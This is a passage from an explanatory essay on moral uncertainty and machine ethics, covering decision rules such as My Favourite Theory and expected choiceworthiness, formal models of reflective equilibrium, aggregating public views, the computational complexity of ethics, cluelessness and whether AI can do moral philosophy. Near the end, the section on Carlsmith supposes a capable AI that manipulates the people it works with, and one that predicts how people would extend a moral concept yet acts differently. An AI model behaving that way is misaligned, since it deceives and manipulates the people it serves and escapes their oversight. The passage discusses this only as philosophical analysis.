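Under a simpler rule, My Favourite Theory, the department follows the theory it finds most credible, and so chooses A. But the result depends on how we count theories. Suppose the department divides its credence in utilitarianism equally among three versions, which define wellbeing differently but agree about these two programmes. Each version then has a credence of about 0.23, so prioritarianism, at 0.3, becomes the favourite. The department now chooses B, though it has learned nothing new about either programme.

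Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who have defended the rule, would count two theories as one only if the person is certain never to face a situation where they conflict. MacAskill and colleagues reply that this leaves everyone with a tiny credence in every theory. They imagine someone with a credence of 2% in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different versions of prioritarianism. Under the rule, she should follow utilitarianism even when all 98 other theories recommend the opposite.

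She would do better to choose the option most likely to be right, a rule called My Favourite Option. However, this rule ignores how much is at stake. In another of MacAskill and colleagues' cases, Susan can give a medicine to a human, give it to a chimpanzee or split it between them. She is 50% confident that chimpanzees' welfare matters. Splitting the medicine is slightly wrong either way, while giving all of it to one of them is either right or extremely wrong. If a right act scores 0, a slight wrong −1 and an extreme wrong −100, splitting has an expected choiceworthiness of −1 and each alternative has −50. Splitting seems sensible, but My Favourite Option excludes it because it has no chance of being right.

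Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, has since found a further problem. He argues that the rule can prescribe a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory in which the person has any credence. The same is true of My Favourite Option and several other rules that avoid comparing theories. We can see how this happens with three equally credible theories and three choices between acting and doing nothing. The numbers show how much better or worse it is to act:

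| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| Theory 2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| Theory 3 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |

Acting has a two-thirds chance of being right each time, so My Favourite Option recommends acting all three times. Under every theory, doing nothing all three times would have been better.

### Credences, a scale and a rule

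These are good reasons to consider the stakes as well as the credences. But the department still had to supply three things before it could calculate that programme B scores 184.

The calculation needed credences as inputs. MacAskill and colleagues argue that we should be reasonably unsure of our moral views, but they deliberately leave aside which credences we ought to have. If the department's credence in utilitarianism had been 0.8, A would have won by 180 to 176. No trial can measure how often prioritarianism is true in the way a medical trial measures how often a drug works.

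MacAskill and colleagues argue that it makes sense to give a moral theory a probability even if the theory is necessarily true or necessarily false, because we can be uncertain of necessary truths. Their example is a bet that pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit is already fixed, but someone who hasn't worked it out could sensibly pay up to 10 cents for the bet. However, the 10-cent figure depends on knowing that each digit turns up about equally often, and a computer could quickly find the digit itself. We have no comparable frequencies for moral theories and no agreed procedure for checking them.

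The department also needed a common scale for the two theories. MacAskill and colleagues acknowledge that there seems to be no principled way to compare utilitarianism with prioritarianism. The table assumes that benefits to people who are better off have the same value under both theories, and that prioritarianism adds extra value for the worse off. The department could instead assume that benefits to the worse off have the same value under both, and that prioritarianism reduces the value of the others. B would then score 160 under both theories, and A would score 180 ÷ 1.5 = 120 under prioritarianism. The expected totals would become 162 for A and 160 for B, which reverses the result without changing either theory's ranking or the credence in it.

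Comparing theories raises the same problem as comparing Ann's and Ben's utilities. When theories can't be compared, MacAskill and colleagues suggest rescaling each theory's scores to have the same variance, a measure of spread. They think this gives every theory equal influence. If we rescale the scores for A and B alone, each theory's better programme scores 1 and the other scores −1. Weighted by credence, A then scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 and B scores −0.4. With only two options, this method always picks the one favoured by the theories with more total credence. Gustafsson criticises this rule, among others.

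Some theories are easier to compare. If two forms of utilitarianism differ only on whether animals count, it is natural to give saving a human life the same value under both. But a natural scale can give one theory overwhelming influence. In an example from the philosopher Brian Hedden, a policy would raise the world's population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average wellbeing from 2 units to 1. Total wellbeing would rise by 12 billion units and average wellbeing would fall by 1. If we treat a unit of each as equal, we should adopt the policy unless we are more than 99.99999999% sure that the average is what matters. Hedden thinks that conclusion seems crazy.

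Finally, the department needed the rule itself. MacAskill and colleagues defend it by arguing that we should treat moral uncertainty like any other kind. They imagine Sophie, who is unsure whether chickens are persons but doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person. They think it would be odd if she had to find out which before deciding what to have for dinner.

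The argument for consistency is strong, but the rule is not morally neutral. Many people give at least a little credence to Peter Singer's view that failing to donate much of one's income to the very poor is as wrong as walking past a drowning child. Nearly everyone agrees that donating is at least permissible. If we consider only moral reasons, the rule then favours donating, however small the credence in Singer's view. MacAskill and colleagues reply that anyone who finds this too demanding should already have lowered their credence in Singer's view, and that raising the objection again would count it twice. They may be right, but in this simple case lowering that credence wouldn't change the recommendation unless it fell to zero.

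### Doubts about the rule

The department might also doubt that maximising expected choiceworthiness is the right rule. It would then need a rule for deciding between rules, and it might doubt that one as well, which seems to lead to an infinite regress.

MacAskill and colleagues reply that a person could have doubts at any given level without having doubts at every level at once. They add that human minds are limited, and that it is hard even to understand what uncertainty at the fourth level would mean. A person can therefore go up until she reaches a level where she has no doubts, perhaps because she has never thought about it, and follow the rule at that level.

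A machine could work through more levels of higher rules than a person could, and sometimes this would help. Suppose one rule gives B a lead of 4 over A and another gives it a lead of −2. Two higher rules each average these figures, but the first puts three-quarters of the weight on 4 and the second puts three-quarters on −2. They give leads of 2.5 and −0.5. Repeating the step with the same weights gives 1.75 and 0.25, then 1.375 and 0.625. The gap halves each time and both figures approach 1, so B comes out ahead even though there is still doubt at every level about which rule to use.

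However, this only works if all the higher rules take averages of this sort on a common scale. Someone who doubts that they do will also doubt the whole procedure. MacAskill and colleagues concede that their theory applies even to people who reject it, but they argue that no theory can avoid this, since somebody might reject even the rule "Deal with moral uncertainty however you like". Their replies stop the regress for practical purposes, but they don't show that a calculation can supply its own first rule.

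### Calculating a reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers choose between moral theories by seeking reflective equilibrium, the state reached by adjusting principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. A program that followed this method would start from what somebody already believes and would not have to assume utilitarianism or any other moral theory.

Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, turned the method into a formal model. The model has a fixed list of sentences about a topic and a fixed record of which sentences imply which others. The person accepts some of these sentences, her commitments, and adopts a theory made up of one or more principles from the list. The model scores the combination on three measures:

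- **Fit** falls when a commitment contradicts the theory or doesn't follow from it. It falls by less when the theory implies something the person hasn't accepted.
- **Simplicity** is highest when a theory has a single principle. Extra principles lower it, though by less if the theory implies a lot.
- **Faithfulness** falls when she gives up a commitment she started with. She can add new ones at no cost.

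Each measure has a maximum of 1. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues combine them as follows:

score = 0.35 × fit + 0.55 × simplicity + 0.10 × faithfulness

The program finds the theory that scores best with the current commitments, then finds the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and colleagues proved that the program always stops.

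Their examples use seven sentences. We can think of two as rival principles, P and Q, and the rest as judgements about cases, numbered 1 to 5. P implies judgements 1, 2 and 3 and the denial of 4. Q implies judgements 3, 4 and 5 and the denial of 2. Someone who starts by accepting all five judgements can't keep them all and accept either principle. In the table, we compare three ways she could make her beliefs match a theory exactly. The last column uses different weights: 0.5 for fit, 0.2 for simplicity and 0.3 for faithfulness.

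| Theory | Starting judgements kept | Score with the original weights | Score with the different weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| P alone | 1, 2, 3 | 0.992 | 0.976 |
| P and judgement 5 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.987 | 0.990 |
| All five judgements, with no general principle | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.820 | 0.935 |

With the original weights, a simple theory is worth the loss of two judgements, but with the other weights she should keep judgement 5 as a principle of its own. The choice of weights therefore determines which moral theory she ends up with, even though neither set of weights is a moral theory.

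Her starting point matters too. With the original weights, Q alone scores the same as P alone, and a random choice determines which one the program reaches. If she starts by denying judgement 4 instead of accepting it, P is the only best result. But the final theory can differ from her initial beliefs. If she starts with Q and judgements 1, 2 and 3, she ends up accepting P and rejecting Q.

Beisbart and colleagues also ran the program from 500 random starting points, and in 95% of the runs it ended in a state with the highest possible score. When they varied the weights at random instead, it did so in 88% of runs. The procedure is therefore good at finding a high score, but these results don't show that the highest-scoring theory is true, because the model contains no independent information about which theory is true.

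*Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* (Freivogel and Cacean, 2024) tested this model and three variants over a much wider range of settings. The results depended so heavily on the weights, the number of sentences and other details that they supported no general conclusion about how well the models perform. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) used a separate model to study agreement between people. The model ensured that every individual reached an equilibrium, but the community as a whole rarely settled on a small number of equilibria.

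Someone therefore has to set the weights. Beisbart and colleagues consider letting each person set her own, letting them depend on the topic, or searching for weights that produce the results supporters of the method expect. The last option is a sensible way to calibrate a model, but it uses people's judgements about good reasoning as the standard. The model also treats all starting commitments as equally firm, though Beisbart and colleagues say it would be easy to add weights for these. A person who is sure that torturing a child is wrong, and only inclined to think that white lies are permissible, should be less ready to give up the first judgement than the second.

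Reflective equilibrium still comes closest to a computed choice of theory. Utilitarians and prioritarians can both accept that a theory should fit our considered judgements without being needlessly complicated, so the standard doesn't favour either of them from the start. They may disagree again about how much fit to give up for simplicity, since many utilitarians are more willing than many of their critics to give up judgements that conflict with a single principle.

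### Asking everyone instead

If philosophers can't agree on a theory, a designer could ask the public and program the machine to follow the collective answer. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this moves the moral choice elsewhere without avoiding it. As with surveys of utilities, someone must choose whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers.

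Their main example is a system that decides whether to remove a post containing the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. Removing the post respects norms about protecting children but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up violates those norms but avoids suppressing the document and keeps a public-domain picture available. Removal therefore has one point in its favour, and leaving the post up has two. If only options with at least two points in favour are permissible, the system must leave the post up. But if a single point against an option rules it out, neither option is permissible.

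Asking people which option they prefer would avoid these rules about points. But the designer would then have to decide whether to ask the platform's users, the general public or historians, and whether the woman in the photograph, who is still alive, should have a special say. Baum and Slavkovik also point out that some decisions may not be the group's to make. A person who thinks nudity is wrong may want her own phone to block pictures of it, whatever most people think.

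The method of combining views can decide the result even if everyone takes part. Suppose 40% of voters are utilitarians who favour programme A, 30% are prioritarians who favour B, and 30% favour B because the department promised it. If people vote on theories, utilitarianism gets the most votes and the department funds A. If they vote on programmes, B wins by 60 to 40. The voters hold the same views in both cases, so the difference comes only from the designer's choice of ballot.

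Defenders of the democratic approach can reply that they never meant to discover the true theory. Baum and Slavkovik cite work by Gabriel and Keeling, who would derive principles for AI systems from a fair process of deliberation, and by Conitzer and colleagues, who want to use the theory of collective choice to handle conflicting human feedback. When a machine makes decisions for people who disagree about morality, a fair process can give those who lose a reason to accept the outcome. They would have no such reason if engineers had chosen utilitarianism because they found it more convincing.

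This is a good reply, but it answers the question of which principles a shared machine may act on, not which moral theory is true. We may need an answer to the first question long before anyone settles the second. The reply also relies on a moral standard, fairness, though people with very different theories may be able to agree that a process was fair. That agreement could break down over whether animals or future generations should have representatives, because they can't vote and the theories differ on how much they count. Baum and Slavkovik don't reject collective decisions either. They want designers to state their assumptions and leave them open to challenge and revision.

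### Whether precision counts in a theory's favour

A guest essay on the website Reducing Suffering proposes another way to choose a moral theory, which is to test each one by trying to program it, since a machine needs exact instructions. The essay argues that theories based on duties fail because they depend on distinctions that nobody can define for every possible agent, such as the difference between killing someone and letting them die. It also argues that nobody can define pleasure for every possible agent without referring to what the agent prefers. It concludes that preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy preferences, is the best candidate.

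Precision can't be enough by itself. "Choose whichever option comes first in the alphabet" is an exact rule that would always select programme A over programme B, but nobody would regard its exactness as evidence for it. The argument also needs the claim that preference utilitarianism is the only plausible theory we can make precise.

That claim is doubtful, because logics of obligation can express theories based on duties. Fisher and colleagues also discuss attempts to rewrite such theories as instructions to bring about the best consequences. This is always possible if we count enough features of the situation as "consequences", such as the fact that someone broke a promise. But the rewriting is then trivial, so the fact that a theory fits a maximising format is almost no evidence for or against it.

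Preference utilitarianism isn't precise yet either. The essay says we still have to define an object's preferences, and it suggests that they come in degrees, with people having stronger preferences than mice, and mice stronger ones than bacteria. A programmer would need to know how much stronger. If a person's preferences counted for a billion times as much as a bacterium's, the preferences of the trillions of bacteria in her gut would outweigh her own. Writing a number into the program would make the theory exact, but the programmer would need moral reasons for choosing that number.

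The essay's other main argument is that preference utilitarianism avoids outcomes that nobody wants, because the machine would take everyone's objections into account. This is less reassuring about an outcome that most people want and a minority dreads.

The demand for precision still has a more modest use. If every attempt to state a theory exactly produces a contradiction, that is good evidence that something in the theory is wrong. Programming can also expose gaps in a theory, as the Andersons argued, but a gap is not always a mistake. A theory may be right to say that there is no exact point at which a risk becomes unacceptable. A rival theory that sets the limit at 3.7% is easier to program, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

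### Discovering moral truths or working out what people would endorse

The guest essay compares ethics to mathematics, where people had to adopt axioms before they could prove anything. It says that a machine could find the right ethical system by itself only if moral realism were true. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes, and that reasoning can sometimes discover them. The essay rejects this view.

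If realism is true, there is a right answer to whether benefits to the worse off should count for more. A machine could be better than we are at finding it, perhaps by noticing arguments we have missed. But it would still need evidence, and the most obvious evidence is our moral judgements, which are useful only if they tend to track the truth. We also have no independent way to check its choice of moral theory, as we could check its answer about the 1,000th digit of π. If the machine found P and Q equally well supported, it would need better evidence, because the two principles are incompatible and at most one can be true.

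Suppose that morality depends on what people would endorse on reflection. The question is then partly about human psychology, and a machine with a good enough model of people could predict the answer. A calculated equilibrium might be more than evidence for a theory, because the theory would be correct in virtue of resulting from the right sort of reflection. But someone would have to specify what counts as the right sort, including how much a person may change her mind for the sake of simplicity. A tie between P and Q might mean that both are acceptable. And if Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model is a good guide to real communities, a machine that predicted everyone's considered views perfectly could predict many different ones.

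## Whether more computing power would change the answer

A more powerful computer could help with moral questions in three ways. It could get through more of a calculation that someone has already set up, predict the effects of an act more accurately, or reason better about which ends are worth pursuing. One of these gains need not bring the others. For example, a computer that compares a trillion plans a second may still be unable to predict their effects. Even with perfect predictions, it might have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

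### More plans than a computer can compare

In *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, Stenseke (2023) examined how the effort of following a moral theory grows as the situation gets more complicated. He measured effort in steps rather than seconds, because a new computer and one from the 1960s need the same number of steps to carry out the same procedure. A problem is tractable if the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. It is intractable if, for example, every extra item doubles the number of steps.

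His first example is a salad bar. Someone who takes every ingredient she likes only has to consider each one once. But she may like pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes separately and find them disgusting together. If any combination can taste different from its parts, she has to consider every possible salad to be sure of finding the best one, and *n* ingredients make 2ⁿ − 1 salads. Acts can interact in the same way. For example, either of two drugs alone might help a patient, but both together might kill her.

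| Possible acts | Combinations | Time at a billion a second | Time at a trillion a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 1 second | 0.001 seconds |
| 50 | 1.13 × 10¹⁵ | 13 days | 19 minutes |
| 60 | 1.15 × 10¹⁸ | 37 years | 13 days |
| 70 | 1.18 × 10²¹ | 37,000 years | 37 years |

(Stenseke's preprint gives 37 billion years for 60 items at a billion a second, but that is the figure for one a second.)

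A machine a thousand times faster can therefore handle only about ten more acts in the same time, because ten doublings multiply the work by 1,024. The order of the acts may matter too, as when a doctor has to stabilise a patient before operating. If it does, four acts give 64 plans instead of 15. Checking every plan for 17 acts would take 11 days at a billion plans a second, and a machine a thousand times faster could handle only two more acts in that time.

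These figures are for the worst case, in which nobody knows which acts affect each other. Kidney exchange programs can handle far more options because a plan's value is the sum of the values of its exchanges, so the solver can rule out most plans without evaluating each one. Suppose that 60 acts fall into 12 groups of five, and that only acts in the same group affect each other. A computer then has to compare only 31 combinations in each group, or 372 in all, which saves more time than using a computer a trillion times faster would.

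### Consequences, rules and virtues

Stenseke studied the problems a machine would have to solve under three families of moral theory. For theories that judge acts by their consequences, he first assumed that the machine could find the value of any plan in one step. With *n* available acts, choosing the best single act then takes about *n* steps, and choosing the best plan of up to two acts takes about *n*². If a plan can include any number of acts, the number of steps doubles with each additional available act.

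A real machine also has to work out what each plan would lead to. Many systems do this with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects that gives the probability of each event once its causes are known. If the events form a simple chain, calculating the probabilities is tractable. For networks in general it is intractable, and so is approximating them to a guaranteed accuracy. (Like most results of this kind, this assumes a conjecture called P ≠ NP, which nobody has proved but nearly all computer scientists accept. It states that some problems have no fast solution even though anyone can quickly check a proposed answer.)

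Stenseke rejects the common view that following rules is simple. A machine that had stored the right response to every possible situation could act at once, but somebody would have to work out those responses beforehand, and the machine would have to recognise which situation it was in. He does cite work by Lindner and colleagues, who found that checking a plan against duties takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the problem, while checking it by utilitarian standards is intractable.

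The Golden Rule is a good example. Under its simplest form, a judge who would not want to go to prison himself may never send anyone there. If he has to consider everybody's preferences, testing two possible acts against five preferences from each of 8 billion people takes 80 billion checks. A computer doing a billion checks a second would finish in 80 seconds, but nobody could give it the 40 billion preferences.

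For virtue ethics, Stenseke focused on the ability to learn from experience. A machine that has learned how to handle a kind of situation can respond immediately, so most of the effort goes into its training. According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method beats any other on average across all possible worlds. Suppose a forecaster has to predict sun or rain for three days. Any method she uses will be right every day in one of the eight possible sequences of weather, wrong every day in another, and right half the time overall. She can do better only if the weather has patterns and her method suits them.

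Given some assumptions of this sort, learning can need surprisingly few examples. If one of a finite number of candidate rules is correct, then the number of examples that is enough to find a good one is

*n* = (1/ε) × ln(*H*/δ)

where *H* is the number of candidates, ε is the share of new cases that the machine may get wrong, and δ is the chance that its training fails. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 1% and a 5% chance of failure, about 1,700 examples are enough. With a billion candidates, the machine needs only about 700 more.

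That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to teach a machine what courage is. However, finding the rule that fits the examples can be intractable, and the formula holds only if the examples are labelled correctly and resemble the cases the machine will handle later. If the teachers label recklessness as courage, the machine will learn their mistake.

Stenseke stresses that theory and practice differ here. Modern machine learning often works much better than anyone can yet explain, so a proof that some kind of learning is hard in general is weak evidence that a particular system will fail.

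### Problems that no program can solve

Undecidable problems are worse than intractable ones, because no program can give the right answer in every case, however long it runs. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that one such problem is determining whether any given program will eventually stop. Faster hardware cannot make an undecidable problem decidable.

Ethics contains such problems too. Imagine a relief agency that learns about a famine from patchy reports, has to act on them every week, and wants the best results over the whole of the future. No program can find the best policy for every problem of this type. If the agency looks only fifty years ahead, a program can find the best policy in principle, although the problem is generally intractable. But ignoring everyone who lives after that is a moral decision, and the agency would be making it to get a problem it could compute.

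Stenseke also reports an undecidable problem in a logic of agency that philosophers use to build theories of obligation. No program can determine, for every statement in one part of that logic, whether it could be true. The computer proofs of Arrow's and Sen's theorems avoided this difficulty because they had to check only a finite number of cases.

He also mentions a more sceptical argument. Rice's theorem implies that no program can determine, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He suggests by analogy that no moral language can be decidable while people disagree about what moral words mean. The analogy is poor because Rice's theorem is about questions with definite answers, such as whether a program ever prints the number 7. If two people disagree about whether a white lie is "dishonest", there may be no definite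 answer, and they could settle the question by agreeing on a definition.

An undecidable problem can also have many easy cases. A program whose only instruction is "print 7" will obviously stop. Similarly, a program might correctly answer every question a hospital ever asks it, even though no program can correctly answer every question of that form.

### Answers that are good enough

Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, but a moral reasoner doesn't have to be perfect. He concentrates on exact solutions because the theories he studies require the best act, not merely a good one, and because anyone who accepts an approximation has to say how close is close enough. If the best plan is worth 100 and the approximation only 50, the difference might be fifty lives.

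But people can often say how close to the best plan is close enough. If a program guarantees a plan worth at least 99% of the best one, a health department should usually accept that plan today rather than wait 37 years for the best one.

Some problems are intractable even to approximate. In one of Stenseke's examples, a kindergarten has more children than babysitters, and the manager has to keep deciding whom to watch next because an unwatched child may get into mischief. As before, the proof concerns the hardest cases of the general problem, and most kindergartens manage in practice.

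People can't compare a quintillion plans in their heads either, so if intractability showed that machines can't reason morally, it would show the same about people. The rules of thumb Mill recommended would be useful even to the fastest computer anyone could build, though the computer could test them more thoroughly than he could.

Agents can even do better because they can calculate less. Suppose two self-interested players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. When both know that they will play exactly 100 rounds, each has a reason to defect in the last one, because the other can't retaliate. Since both can foresee this, they have no reason to cooperate in round 99 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. They end up with 100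 points each instead of 300. Stenseke cites a proof by Neyman that cooperation can become stable if the players' memories are too small to count the rounds. A utilitarian machine would cooperate anyway, so the danger comes from giving more computing power to agents with selfish aims.

### Effects too distant to predict

All this assumes that somebody knows what each act would lead to. In 2000, the philosopher James Lenman argued that we know almost nothing about this. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. Sparing her seems good, but she turns out to be a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler.

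Ordinary acts can have such effects too. If the man with the free Saturday drives to see his mother, he slightly delays other drivers, who get home at different times. Some of them may conceive different children as a result. Those children will have their own children, and after a few centuries the world may contain an entirely different set of people. His mother's pleasure is tiny compared with these effects. So if the right act is the one with the best consequences overall, he apparently has no idea which act is right.

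The usual reply is that unforeseeable effects cancel out. Suppose a donation does 10 units of foreseeable good, and its distant effects will be either 1,000,000 units of good or 1,000,000 units of harm. If these are equally likely, the donation's expected value is still 10 units. The donor may well do enormous harm, but she has no more reason to expect harm than good. Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, accepted this reply in 2016 for cases of what she called simple cluelessness, where we have no evidence either way.

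She thought it failed for complex cluelessness, where evidence points in both directions. Bed nets save children from malaria, which may make the population larger. But parents may have fewer children once they expect them all to survive, and a larger population could be good or bad for the people in it. We have no reason to think these considerations balance exactly. If the chance of the good distant result is 49.999% instead of 50%, the distant effects have an expected value of −20 units, and the expected value of the donation falls to −10.

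Better prediction would help with some of this. A computer could compare how family size changed in thousands of districts where child mortality fell, while a researcher might manage twenty. Averages are also easier to predict than particular events. Demographers can estimate how many children will be born in a district in 2060, but nobody can say which children they will be.

Other effects would remain unpredictable. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors keep growing. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every three days. Measuring today's conditions a thousand times more accurately would keep forecasts useful for another 30 days, and measuring them a million times more accurately would add 60. Adding a century would require measurements more than 2¹²⁰⁰⁰ times as accurate. A faster computer couldn't provide that accuracy, because it can only process the measurements it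 receives.

People are also hard to predict because they react to what they expect others to do. If a machine considers four possible models of another agent, and each of those contains four models of the machine, and so on for four levels, it has 4⁴ = 256 planning problems to solve. Each extra level multiplies the work by four. The deeper levels may be of little use, though. Stenseke cites simulated games in which agents gained hardly anything by reasoning beyond the second level.

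More research can also make a decision harder. A donor who considers only the lives saved will favour the bed nets. She may change her mind when she thinks about population growth, change it back when she learns about falling birth rates, and change it again when she considers how many animals the extra people will eat. A machine that found a hundred more effects might reverse its advice a dozen times, and the next discovery could still reverse it again.

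Suppose that after all this work, the best evidence puts the chance of the good distant result between 49.99% and 50.01%. The donation's expected value then lies between −190 and 210. The donor could act on the midpoint, guard against the worst figure, or set aside effects she can't estimate and save the children. She can't learn from any forecast which of these responses is right. Lenman regarded cluelessness as an objection to consequentialism, and someone who thinks she has a duty to help the people in front of her may be much less troubled by it.

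### Whether an AI could do moral philosophy well

Even with a complete forecast, the department would still disagree about how much priority the worse off should have. More computing power would help with that only if a machine could reason about ends better than we do. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog argues that this is likely. The essay gives odds of about 60% that people could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions, but doesn't say when. It also makes the weaker claim that such systems would probably get closer to the right answers than people do, even if they didn't reach them.

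The 60% figure is a personal judgement rather than a calculation, but the essay gives three reasons for it. The first is speed. Philosophy mostly doesn't need experiments, so an AI could make progress without waiting for them. The second is that people already know many things they can't check. We know that the universe is more than five minutes old, although one created five minutes ago with false memories and ready-made fossils would look exactly the same. Evolution never selected our ancestors for being good at philosophy, whereas developers could aim for that directly. The third is that a world with very capable AI would have an enormous amount of intellectual labour available for designing better methods.

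The argument from what we already know is the strongest. It works against the claim that nobody can know an answer they can't check. But almost everyone starts from the same conviction when the question is the age of the universe, so the example gives less support to the idea that a machine could settle a question on which thoughtful people start from different convictions.

The essay also describes how developers might build AI systems that are better at philosophy than people. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, so human philosophers could grade AI systems, and developers could train the systems until they were somewhat better than their graders. Those systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The graders would judge the quality of the reasoning, not whether they agreed with its conclusion. Developers could also train several such series of systems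 and trust the conclusions on which they converged.

Each step can introduce errors. If each generation of graders had a 95% chance of training its successors well, the chance of ten generations without a failure would be about 60%. Agreement between ladders would be good evidence only if the ladders were fairly independent. Three independent systems that are each wrong 30% of the time will all be wrong in 2.7% of cases, but three systems that learned the same prejudice from the same texts could all be wrong in 30%. Mazeika and colleagues found similar utilities in different large language models, which suggests that they could share errors in this way.

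Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the ladder might not lead to a single theory, because the ideal Kantian philosopher may be neither better nor worse than the ideal utilitarian, and also grants that reasoning might only make a thinker's beliefs more coherent. Two very intelligent machines, one starting from utilitarian convictions and the other from prioritarian ones, could each remove every inconsistency from their beliefs and answer every objection in their own terms. They would then defend their views much better than any human philosopher, but they would still disagree about programmes A and B.

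### Choosing methods by their results

Perhaps the most promising proposal, according to the essay, comes from the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would train many highly capable systems that reason in different ways. The systems would differ in how much weight they give to intuitions and in how far they favour simple theories over fitting every detail. They might also differ over whether to trust judgements about particular cases or general principles. Developers would test all of them on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, the physical sciences and forecasting, and then ask the most successful ones about ethics.

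Shulman's plan addresses a problem that the formal model of reflective equilibrium could not solve, which was that somebody had to choose the weights that determined the result. Under the plan, the weights would be set according to a record of success elsewhere. This still presupposes a standard, as any method of calculating which theory to choose must, but utilitarians and their critics could both accept this standard before they knew which theory it favoured.

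Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that the test might not work. A preference for simplicity may do well in physics because the laws of physics are simple, and morality may not be simple. The right starting intuitions may also matter more in ethics than good reasoning, so the test could identify the best reasoner without showing whether its intuitions were sound. Bentham's Bulldog replies that superintelligent systems would probably be free of some common human errors, such as caring no more about a million deaths than about a thousand because we can't picture either.

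Two systems could also tie. Suppose both get 99% of the mathematical questions right and forecast equally well, but one relies on intuitions about cases and arrives at prioritarianism, while the other relies on general principles and arrives at utilitarianism. Their records would give us no reason to prefer either one. Ties may become more common as systems improve, because the best ones would all get nearly everything right. If most of the successful methods led to the same moral theory, that would be better evidence for it than we have now.

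### Philosophy that people would endorse

The philosopher Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, is less confident that there is a right answer to find. He works at Anthropic, but the views are his own. He sees philosophy partly as extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. For example, we learn what "honest" means from everyday examples and then decide whether it applies to something new. He thinks there may be no objectively correct way to do this, especially in ethics. Whether our moral practices allow medical experiments on pigs might depend on how we choose to develop those practices.

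He therefore wants AI to do "human-like philosophy", the kind that people would endorse on reflection. Teaching AI to do this might be more like raising someone in a culture than teaching them science. People may differ in what they would endorse, so developers would still have to decide whose reflection counts.

Carlsmith separates the capability to do this kind of philosophy from the disposition to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to have the capability, because they will understand human reasoning very well, but he worries more about the disposition. A machine could predict exactly how people would extend the concept of honesty and still extend it differently when it acts. If he is right, more computing power mainly helps with the capability, which is the less difficult part.

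His main example is manipulation. A very capable AI could predict how people would respond to almost anything it said, far better than a parent can with a child. It would constantly have to decide which ways of influencing them were acceptable, in situations that no human has faced. It couldn't always ask them, because the same person would approve or object depending on how it explained the situation. To choose an explanation, it would already have to decide which ways of influencing that person were acceptable.

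This example also raises a problem for Carlsmith's own standard. What people would endorse on reflection depends on who guides the reflection, and a persuasive enough machine might lead them to endorse almost anything. We would need to know which kinds of guidance let people reach their own conclusions before we could use their endorsement as a test.

Carlsmith doesn't think everything depends on getting such questions right. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to see that it shouldn't kill everyone or lie about its motives, and people often get philosophical questions wrong without disaster. He suggests that developers could collect good examples of people extending a moral concept in the middle of a real decision, and study how AI systems change their views when they have time to reflect. But he thinks ethics may be harder to evaluate than other subjects with slow feedback. We can wait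 to see whether a political forecast comes true, but even if we see people come to agree on an ethical question, we can't observe whether they are right.

### The contrast with mathematics

AI can improve quickly at tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematical problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro solved six of its problems (13%). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives a score of 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claimed 98% for that model. Epoch AI had corrected the problem set by then, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, but the improvement is far too large for the corrections to explain.

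OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems in Tier 4, which is a reason for caution about the company's own figures. However, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that OpenAI hadn't seen, so there was no sign that access had helped.

Nothing similar has happened in tests of moral reasoning, where smaller models often beat larger ones on MoReBench's uncorrected scores. Even a score of 98% would be hard to interpret. A mathematical answer is right or wrong under clear standards, whoever wrote the problem. On a moral test, a utilitarian examiner would mark a machine down for choosing programme B, while a prioritarian might mark it down for choosing A. A score of 98% on either test would show only that the machine can predict the examiner's judgements.

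Some questions in moral philosophy have checkable answers, such as whether an argument is valid or whether a set of precise principles contains a contradiction. Systems that can solve problems like those in FrontierMath should be very good at answering them, and may find conflicts between moral principles that are much less obvious than the ones Geist and Endriss found. Philosophers would then have to give up or repair some theories they now defend. But as far as anyone knows, utilitarianism and prioritarianism are both consistent, so the department could still have two rankings even after a machine had found every contradiction in ethics.
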